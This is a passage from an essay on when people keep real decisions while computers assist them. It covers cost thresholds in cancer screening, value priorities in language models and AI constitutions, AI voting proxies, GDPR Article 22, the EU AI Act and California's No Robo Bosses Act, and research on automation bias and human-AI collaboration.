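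### Why a diagnosis needs a threshold

A screening program may only be able to estimate the probability, p, that a patient has cancer. Someone has to decide how high p must be before the clinic calls the patient back for more tests. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, including worry and needless tests, and let M be the harm from missing a cancer.

If the clinic calls the person back, there is a chance of 1 − p that she is healthy, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does not, the expected cost is pM. The clinic should therefore call her back when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

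p > F/(F + M)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad.

Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people. The program gives 800 of them a 0.05 probability of cancer, 150 a probability of 0.2 and 50 a probability of 0.6. If these estimates are right, 100 people have cancer, with 40 in the largest group and 30 in each of the others. The table compares two thresholds with calling everyone back.

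| Whom the clinic calls back | People called back | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total cost if M = F | Total cost if M = 9F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 90F | 650F |
| Those above 0.1 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 180F | 500F |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 900F | 900F |

The program makes the same predictions in every row. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as a false alarm should choose the threshold of 0.5, and someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should choose 0.1. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the clinic would still have to decide what to do about people whose predictions remained uncertain.

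Values affect the probability as well as the threshold. Schneier could reply that the program should report only the probability and let people choose the threshold, but that would deal only with the threshold. Suppose three in five of the cancers in each group grow so slowly that they would never harm anyone, and the clinic decides to look only for the others. The probability for the middle group then falls from 0.2 to 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, the clinic would no longer call back those 150 people, although nothing in their scans had changed. Whoever chose which cancers the program should count would therefore have made part of the decision about whom to call back.

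This supports Johnson's claim that values are intertwined with computer decisions, but it does not show that people cannot choose those values. People can find at least two places where values enter the screening program, the threshold and the definition of a cancer, and can make both choices themselves. Her conclusion is more convincing for systems in which values enter in thousands of places, or in places nobody can find.

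### Whether people can choose the costs themselves

The formula requires only the ratio of M to F, and often only a rough one, so nobody has to put a price on a missed cancer, which many people would refuse to do. In the example, any ratio between 4 and 19 puts the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2, so the clinic calls back the same 200 people. A panel of patients and doctors could disagree about whether a miss is 6 or 15 times as bad as a false alarm and still agree on whom to call back.

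The panel could also consider the choice without the formula. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 finds 30 more cancers and causes 120 more false alarms. The clinic could ask the panel members whether they would send four healthy people for a biopsy to find one more cancer. They might find this hard to answer, but they would understand what they were deciding.

Different people can use different ratios. Suppose two women each have a probability of 0.2. One thinks a miss would be three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.25, so she can reasonably skip the extra tests. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.1, so she should have them. Each woman can set her own ratio because she would suffer the consequences of both kinds of mistake.

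That would not work for bail. A false alarm harms the defendant, whom the court jails needlessly, but if the court releases someone who fails to return, much of the harm falls on other people. The defendant would have reason to choose a very high threshold, and the others a low one. A legislature or court has to choose for all of them, and if it publishes its ratio, people can at least argue about it.

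### What happens when a program learns the costs

If nobody chooses F and M, the program's results will still reflect some ratio between them. Engineers might train it to get as many answers right as possible, which counts every mistake equally and leads to a threshold of 0.5. In the example, the program would then be right for 91 percent of people, compared with 82 percent at a threshold of 0.1 and 90 percent if it never called anyone back. But with the 0.5 threshold, it would miss 70 of the 100 cancers.

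The clinic could instead have the program infer from doctors' past decisions how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose the clinic used to have only 50 follow-up appointments, so the doctors called back only the 50 people at highest risk. A program that assumed these decisions reflected the doctors' values would estimate that they considered a miss at most four times as bad as a false alarm. In fact, they may have considered it 15 times as bad but had no appointments for the other 150 people. If the clinic later opened 150 more appointments, the program would leave them empty.

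Wolfram also points out that an AI that learns from examples has to extrapolate to new cases in ways people cannot predict. People can read a written rule, he says, although they still cannot work out all its consequences. The safest way to set the threshold is therefore for people to write down the ratio and let the program learn the probabilities from data.

### The values in language models

Language models have no single ratio for people to write down. Developers often train them on people's preferences between answers. A person may prefer an answer because it is kinder, shorter or more accurate, and developers can't tell from the choice which reason mattered. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, calls such signals imperfect proxies for what developers want to teach.

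Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in practice. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers relied more on interpretation than on facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each of these conversations. The study found 3,307 different values, and only 1.4 percent of the conversations contained none.

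That figure is high partly because Huang and colleagues counted as a value any consideration about what is good or appropriate that seemed to guide an answer. The most common values were helpfulness and professionalism, and few people would insist on reserving those for people. Other values affect the advice more. For example, if someone complains that her job does not suit her, the model may suggest reshaping the job, which puts her agency first, or using it to learn new skills, which puts her professional growth first. She may not have said which matters more to her.

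In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied what models do when two values conflict. They used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that made a model trade one value against another. In one, a manager wants a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. Twelve models answered, and an AI scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

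The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Answers from Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, those from Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and those from OpenAI and xAI models emphasised efficiency. A company that switches suppliers to save money may therefore also change the priorities behind the advice its staff receive.

Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the rules that OpenAI publishes for them. AI judges found fault with all five answers on 9.7 percent of the requests where the models differed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they differed least. Some of the rules contradicted each other. The judges also interpreted the rules differently, and any two of them agreed on only about 70 percent of answers. The requests were meant to provoke conflicts, so everyday requests would probably cause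 fewer problems. But priorities matter when values conflict, and the written rules had not fully settled them for these cases.

### Writing the values down

Some developers train a model on a written constitution, like the one Anthropic published for Claude. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets people read, cite and dispute the model's values, which preference data leave unstated. The paper proposes that citizens help write and revise the constitution in countries that build their own models, and uses Denmark as its example.

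Under their proposal, the people drafting the constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if they agree on it after discussion. It is contested if a group still objects because of its values once everyone has the relevant facts, and the constitution then includes the group's version alongside the main one. It is underdetermined if they deliberately leave it open, for example because the model will operate under several countries' laws. Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority versions to dissenting opinions in court, which later majorities sometimes adopt.

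In a simulation of the process, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the committee that made the decisions. That condition is hard to meet, because anyone who wanted to control the model would try to control the committee.

Even a well-run committee could not settle every priority. *Alignment Plausibility* notes that existing constitutions do not tell a model to withhold reassurance that would reinforce a patient's avoidance. Suppose an anxious man asks for the tenth time whether his headache is a brain tumour. Reassuring him would comfort him now, but may make it harder to stop asking. The model has to put either his comfort or his recovery first, even if its constitution tells it to care about both. The paper calls for a clinical constitution that allows for a range of approaches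 to therapy and is written with the relevant professions and people who have experience of illness.

People can check whether a model follows the priorities they write down. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes experiments with a 26-clause constitution that covers ten values and ranks some above others. The researchers reversed a priority while leaving the user's request unchanged, and counted an answer as a violation if it still protected the value that now ranked lower. If a model gives the same answer whichever value people rank first, they do not control that priority.

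Wolfram also favours an AI constitution, but warns that the people who write it could not foresee all its consequences. Human legal systems deal with this by adding laws and precedents. He fears there would be no way to make such repairs if AIs ran everything autonomously under a fixed constitution. People therefore have good reason to keep the power to amend it and to review regularly what the AIs have done under it.

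### An AI that votes for you

If people could describe their values well enough, they might keep their goals and hand over the decisions to computers. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that learns a voter's preferences from her past votes and their conversations. It would need to consult her only when it was unsure of her position on a ballot question. Ballots could then include hundreds of questions, and eventually millions of proxies might debate and vote on laws.

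Schneier gives immigration policy as an example of a question that people should decide, yet a proxy could vote on it. He could reply that the voter has already made the value judgement and the proxy only applies it. That reply works if the voter has voted for every increase in library funding and the new question is whether to increase it again.

A proxy works less well if the council wants to pay for the library by cancelling a bus route. When the voter has always supported both libraries and buses, her record doesn't show which she would give up for the other. If the proxy votes anyway, it sets a priority for her, which Moor's rule forbids. A good proxy would recognise the conflict and ask her which she prefers.

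It would not always recognise one. Suppose the proxy votes without asking on 180 questions a year and correctly predicts her view on 95 percent of them. It will cast nine votes she would have cast differently, and she may never find out which. To check its accuracy, she could vote on 20 randomly chosen questions herself each year before seeing its predictions. Schneier and Sanders propose a similar check, in which the proxy confirms its guesses with the voter and learns how often it needs to consult her.

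Proxies built on the same model may all lean the same way, whereas many unrelated mistakes would cancel out. Suppose 520,000 of a million voters oppose a new law. If a bias shared by their proxies turns 3 percent of all the votes from no to yes, the law passes with 510,000 votes, even though each voter could find her own proxy quite reliable.

The proxy might also change what the voter wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which an AI adapts to its user but also follows its developer's fixed constitution. The AI's values settle at a weighted average of the two:

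A = (1 − c)V + cC

Here V is the user's position, C is the constitution's position, and c is the constitution's share of the weight. The user's position then moves towards A.

Suppose two voters rate the importance of low taxes at 80 and 20 out of 100, the constitution's position is 50, and c is 0.2. Their AIs settle at 74 and 26. If each voter moves a tenth of the way towards her AI every year, and the AIs keep readjusting, the gap between the voters shrinks by 2 percent a year. After 20 years it has fallen from 60 points to about 40. The numbers are invented, and many other things influence real voters. But the example shows how a proxy could represent each voter fairly accurately every year and still gradually draw both towards its developer's position.

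### Goals that people form by deciding

A proxy can follow only the preferences a voter already has. Schneier and Sanders say that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and they worry that a voter who lets proxies argue for her may lose any conviction of her own. This is a more serious problem for Moor's limit than occasional wrong votes, because if people work out their goals partly by deciding particular cases, they cannot leave every case to computers and still set their own goals.

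Moor himself later gave some support to this view, writing in a paper on computer ethics that people discover what they value as they consider different policies, and that new values emerge when computers make new actions possible (Moor, 1985). This is consistent with his earlier claim that basic goals stay fairly constant. People may always have cared about fairness, but they may not know what it requires of a program that ranks job applicants until they have looked at some of its rankings.

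The screening panel could have the same experience. Its members might decide beforehand that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Then they meet some of the 140 healthy people whom the clinic called back, including a man who developed an infection after his biopsy. They might lower the ratio to three, or keep it at nine with a better understanding of how false alarms harm people. People who adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit reach what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium", a term John Rawls made famous.

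*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares training AI with the work of judges, applies a similar idea to constitutions. It suggests that people who write principles for an AI should also discuss example cases, including some in which the principles conflict. Their conclusions would show what the principles mean and which should take precedence. The AI could then apply these conclusions to new cases, so people would not have to decide every case themselves.

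Deciding cases can also distort people's goals. A doctor who has worked for years at a clinic with 50 appointments may come to believe that people with a one-in-five chance of cancer do not need more tests, because she has learned to accept the shortage of appointments. A panel that can see what other clinics do, or a program that shows her how many cancers she is missing, might help her more than deciding another thousand cases would.

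Not every goal depends on practice. A parent doesn't have to decide a series of cases to learn that he wants his children to be safe. For many other goals, a conversation might be enough. Wolfram imagines an AI that draws out and debates a voter's preferences before summarising them. This could help her think about libraries and buses, but she might answer less carefully than if her answer would close a library or end a bus service. The AI's questions could also influence what she says.

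The reply therefore makes Moor's limit wider than he thought, though people still need not make every judgement themselves. Besides choosing their basic goals, they have to decide enough cases to find out what those goals mean in practice. For screening, a panel might review 50 cases a year and leave the rest to the program. A voter might answer 20 ballot questions herself and let her proxy answer the other 180. Nobody knows whether these numbers would be enough. Some decisions also come too rarely for people to make a few themselves and leave the rest to a computer. A woman may choose a career only once or twice, and if she lets a computer choose, she may have no later case in which to work out what she wanted.

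## Whether a person who is helped by a computer still decides

A woman who asks a computer which career would suit her, and then chooses one herself, seems to have kept the decision. In practice, the principle often amounts to advice that computers should support people and people should decide. Lawmakers have applied this advice to loans and dismissals. It is good advice only if the person still decides after seeing the computer's answer, and if any harm her involvement does to the results is worth accepting.

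### What three laws count as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, says the word "solely" has long been a concern. An employer might hope to escape the rule by having somebody glance at each result before it takes effect. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are meant to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

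*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weighting behind it secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every loan applicant whose score was too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that where a bank relies that strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise SCHUFA would escape the rule because a bank had the last word, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

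Under the ruling, the bank staff's influence on the decision matters, not just who signs the letter. A refusal rate alone cannot measure that influence. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 people with low scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may have examined all 100 files and found good reason to disagree with the score in only three.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft compromise between member states dropped the change. The amendments to the regulation are not yet law. Member states have agreed a negotiating position, and talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy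 concerns*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee how they work, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires two people to confirm each result only for some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. For other high-risk systems, somebody must be able to overrule the computer, but nobody has to decide each case.

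These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). In June 2026, the EU adopted an amendment that postponed them. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

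California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the computer's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, and provide a human contact.

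National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the act does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a score was only one factor among several. The act also lets the reviewer use the same data as the computer. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed in June, required an independent investigation.

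*California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads an employee's timecards and reports that she is often absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file, finds that she is on protected leave, and rejects the report. But a reviewer who looked only at the timecards would find the same absences and corroborate the report without learning anything that could change the reviewer's mind.

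"Corroborate" is also an odd word for deciding. A reviewer corroborates an answer she already has by finding support for it, whereas someone deciding whether to fire an employee would also look for reasons not to.

### Forty-eight seconds a file

A person's part in a decision can become very small without anyone removing her from it. Suppose a manager in a large company reviews ten employees' files in an eight-hour day, spending 48 minutes on each. The company then buys a program that flags employees for dismissal, and she only has to approve or reject its recommendations. Because this looks like much less work, the company gives her 600 files a day, which leaves her 48 seconds for each if she never takes a break.

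She can still say no, and she may still be deciding in Moor's narrow sense, which is selecting the outcome, but the program now does nearly all the investigating and weighing. She has 48 seconds, which is enough time to compare the program's summary with a few timecards but not to ring a supervisor or find out why someone was away.

The work may also make it easier to agree than to disagree. If approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes five minutes of writing, each rejection uses up the time for six other files. She can finish her 600 files only if she nearly always agrees, even though nobody has told her to.

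ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a computer system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, the doctors who signed the refusals could not have read the patients' records.

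Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a report that one manager in four uses AI "often or all the time" to help decide which employees to dismiss. That figure doesn't measure how many of those managers would have chosen the same people without it.

### When checking makes the results worse

Giving the reviewer more time would not guarantee that she helps. Suppose the program decides 90 percent of 600 files correctly, so it gets 540 right and 60 wrong. If she corrects 30 percent of the errors (18 files) but wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct answers (27 files), that leaves 531 right, or 88.5 percent. The company would have made fewer mistakes without her.

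She does harm even though she is six times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer, because she sees nine correct answers for every error. In general, if the program's accuracy is a, the share of errors she corrects is c, and the share of correct answers she wrongly overrides is w, then

accuracy after review = a + c(1 − a) − wa

Her review raises accuracy only if

a < c/(c + w)

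For this reviewer the limit is 0.30/0.35, or about 86 percent. If the program were right 80 percent of the time, she would raise the accuracy of the final decisions to 82 percent.

A company can't judge the reviewer's work by how often she overrides the program. She changed 45 results, which is good evidence that she was making decisions, but 27 of those changes were mistakes. The results would have been better if she had approved everything, but then she would hardly have decided anything.

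A review can be worth having even if it introduces more errors than it corrects. If each of the 18 errors the reviewer corrected would have made an innocent person lose a job, and each of the 27 she introduced only let someone keep a job for another month, the review was probably worth having. She may also notice that many of the errors concern people on leave and get the program fixed. The formula leaves out that benefit because it treats each file separately.

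The company could also ask her to review fewer files. Suppose the program can flag 100 files for which its confidence is low, and its answers are right for 60 of them. If she is as accurate as before, she will correct 12 of its 40 errors and spoil 3 of its 60 correct answers. The total rises to 549 right, or 91.5 percent, and she has almost five minutes for each file. The Swedish breast screening trial did something similar when it sent only the highest-scoring mammograms to two radiologists. But no person will review the other 500 files, which still contain 20 errors.

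### What happens when people and machines work together

Real reviewers may correct fewer errors than the one in the example because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did slightly better with right suggestions, and chose correctly 46 percent of the time with wrong ones.

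*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias. Makers have to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Being aware of a bias may not be enough to resist it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These physicians scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no such errors.

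These experiments show that bad advice misleads people, but not that advice does more harm than good. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

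When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better still. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse. In detecting fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73 percent accurate, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

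Combinations of people and computers lost accuracy on decision tasks and did significantly better on tasks such as writing or making images, though only about a tenth of the results came from such creative tasks. This is awkward for the advice that computers should support and people should decide, since under that advice they would work together on decisions in particular. But most of the experiments took place before people widely used language models, which can discuss a case as well as give an answer.

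Later trials suggest that being able to discuss a case is not enough. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

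Patients may have even more trouble. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the full descriptions. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they liked. They often left out symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion. Goh and colleagues tested a model from 2023, and Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

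### How long a human partner remains useful

Chess players have had more time than physicians to learn how to work with computers. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could use computers. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, perhaps because neither player made the tactical mistakes that he was good at punishing.

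In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were so good at managing their machines. They didn't understand chess more deeply, but they contributed a skill that the grandmasters and the computers lacked.

Schneier notes that for a while a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone, but now "the best computer simply wins". He expects many other tasks that depend on facts to go through the same stages.

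Under the review formula, this can happen without people getting any worse. As a program improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. A reviewer who corrects 30 percent of errors and spoils 5 percent of correct answers raises the accuracy of a program that is right 80 percent of the time, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90 percent of the time. If the program is right 99 percent of the time and she still corrects 30 percent of its errors, she has to spoil fewer than one correct answer in 300 to improve its accuracy.

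Chess players could see when their help stopped mattering, because every game has a result. A company seldom learns which of the people it dismissed deserved it, so it could keep a reviewer for years after she stopped helping, or let her go while she still helped. The law doesn't solve this problem by always requiring a reviewer or by never requiring one.

The lesson from chess also applies only to people whose job is to improve the result. If a defendant is owed a human judge because a sentence expresses blame, the judge still has a purpose even when a program is better at predicting reoffending.

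### Reviewers who take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong about a particular case. The policies can then do harm, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person checks its results. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and to give evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then review the agency's case.

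Green's proposal would change what California's employers have to prove. Under the act, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer does not have to show that its reviewers ever catch mistakes. It could test this by including 20 files with known errors in the 600 a reviewer checks and counting how many of the 20 she rejects. If she approved them all, her approval of the other 580 would be little evidence that those files were correct.

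In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who are blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but they protect the technology and its makers rather than the passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots misread what was happening. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish argues that automation also contributed, because it had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over at the worst moment.

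The writer Cory Doctorow makes a similar complaint about medicine, saying that a radiologist's job may be "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes" (quoted in Miessler, 2025, *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*). Doctorow calls a person who directs a machine a centaur, and a person whom a machine directs a reverse centaur. Miessler likes the comparison but thinks Doctorow badly underestimates AI. He expects the human part of many jobs, such as delivery driving, to shrink until it disappears. If he is right, the problem of reviewers having 48 seconds a file will be temporary, but that won't help people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

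Reviewers are sometimes at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to supervise its drivers or keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She should have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, which was to watch for hours for something that almost never happens.

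### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer can correct a computer only if she could have done at least part of the task herself. The housing office raised the question of how caseworkers would learn to recognise a strange application if a computer handled all the ordinary ones. Experienced people might also lose their skills.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the earlier period, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the later period, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent.

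A fall of six percentage points is large, but the researchers did not choose at random which doctors would use AI, so something else may have caused it. The centres were busier in the later period, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in three months, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Tired doctors might miss more adenomas even if they had not got used to AI. A trial that gave AI to half the doctors, and then took it away again, could separate the two explanations.

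Experiments on learning provide firmer evidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but they scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Both groups studied the same subject with much the same technology, so the design of the help seems to have made the difference.

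People may also give up judgements that require no special training. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used AI to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her values with the model's, or lead her to act against her own values. For example, Claude might call a user's partner manipulative and write a message ending the relationship, which she then sends unchanged.

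Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 2,100 had a serious potential to replace a user's value judgements, and about one in 6,000 had a serious potential to replace their decisions about what to do. At a million conversations a day, one in 6,000 would still come to more than 160 a day. Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships or health. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others. But when users seemed to have acted on the model's statements about their values or choices, their ratings were lower than average, and some said they should have trusted their own intuition.

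Sharma and colleagues could not see what happened after most conversations, and an AI can misread a transcript. Asking for advice is also different from giving up one's judgement. Someone who sends a message a friend wrote may have thought hard about whether to send it. But the ratings suggest that a company can't judge from users' immediate satisfaction whether they are still deciding for themselves.

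### Designs that leave out the score

Besides its rule against single scores, Neon Vagabond has two other rules for machines that inform people. The machines must draw on records that people entered and can consult separately, and they must split their answers into statements, each linked to the passage that supports it.

The SCHUFA case supports the rule against scores, because banks refused nearly everyone below a certain score. But people do not always follow a score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which had required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The requirement changed their decisions at first, but the judges gradually returned to their old habits. The danger the essay describes is probably greatest where an employer or a bank requires its staff to follow the score.

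Leaving out the score can also make decisions less accurate. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) combined studies in which experts and formulas used the same information to predict how well people would do at work or in education. For job performance, the formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with the actual results, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. An employer who showed a manager the test results and references separately, and let her combine them in her head, would therefore tend to make worse choices than one who used a formula. If the aim is only to predict well, a formula should combine the information. Leaving out the score makes more sense where people disagree about how much each part should count, as with need for housing.

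Experiments give more support to the rule about citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations, which may only make an answer sound true, made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they were given sources they could check them against.

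Sources help only people who have time to read them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit on explanations. When people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made it easier to check the AI's answer than to work it out. A reviewer with 48 seconds could check a link that opens at the right line of a personnel file, but not one that opens a 90-page file at the beginning.

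### Evidence for and against

A computer can also leave out the recommendation and show what counts for and against each possible answer. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. One way to do it is to calculate the weight of each piece of evidence:

weight = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose the claim is that an employee has an attendance problem, and that 40 percent of people with such a problem often miss Mondays, compared with 10 percent of other people. Missing Mondays then has a weight of log 4, or about +0.6, using base-10 logarithms. Suppose also that 5 percent of people with a problem have a doctor's letter on file, compared with 50 percent of the other people the program flags. The letter then has a weight of log 0.1, or −1. The computer shows the manager both weights, and she can look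 at the letter.

The computer could add the two numbers to get −0.4, but that would be a single score again. The sum would also be misleading if the two facts were connected, for instance because the employee has hospital treatment every Monday. A manager who sees the facts separately might notice the connection.

Thao Le and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* by asking people to estimate house sale prices. Those who saw evidence for and against each price range judged more accurately than those who received a recommendation, and relied less on the computer when it was wrong. But they were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. Estimating house prices is very different from deciding whether to fire someone, and the participants had little at stake.

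Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) found a smaller benefit when they asked 80 people to check factual claims. When a language model explained why a claim was true or false, people often believed the explanation even if it was wrong. When the model argued both sides, people were less likely to be misled, but they did no better than people who only read passages from a search engine. An AI that argues both sides can still make the weaker side sound stronger than it is.

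### Asking for the person's view first

Asking a person for her view before she sees the computer's is a simple way to keep her involved in weighing the case. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this method in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two others, making people wait for the AI's answer and making them click to see it. Their 199 participants chose replacements for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. With all three methods, people followed bad advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But the most effective methods were the ones people liked least, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. If a company let its staff choose their own software, they would probably choose software without these methods.

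Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Under the review formula, they may correct more of the AI's errors but also spoil more of its correct answers. Surprisingly, they did not take longer.

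For difficult diagnoses, whether the clinician or the computer gives an opinion first may matter less than what the computer does with the two opinions. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 70 clinicians in which an AI compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only their usual resources scored 75 percent. The improvement with the AI was much larger than Goh and colleagues had found with an ordinary chatbot. The AI alone scored 90 percent, so the clinicians did not clearly improve on its accuracy.

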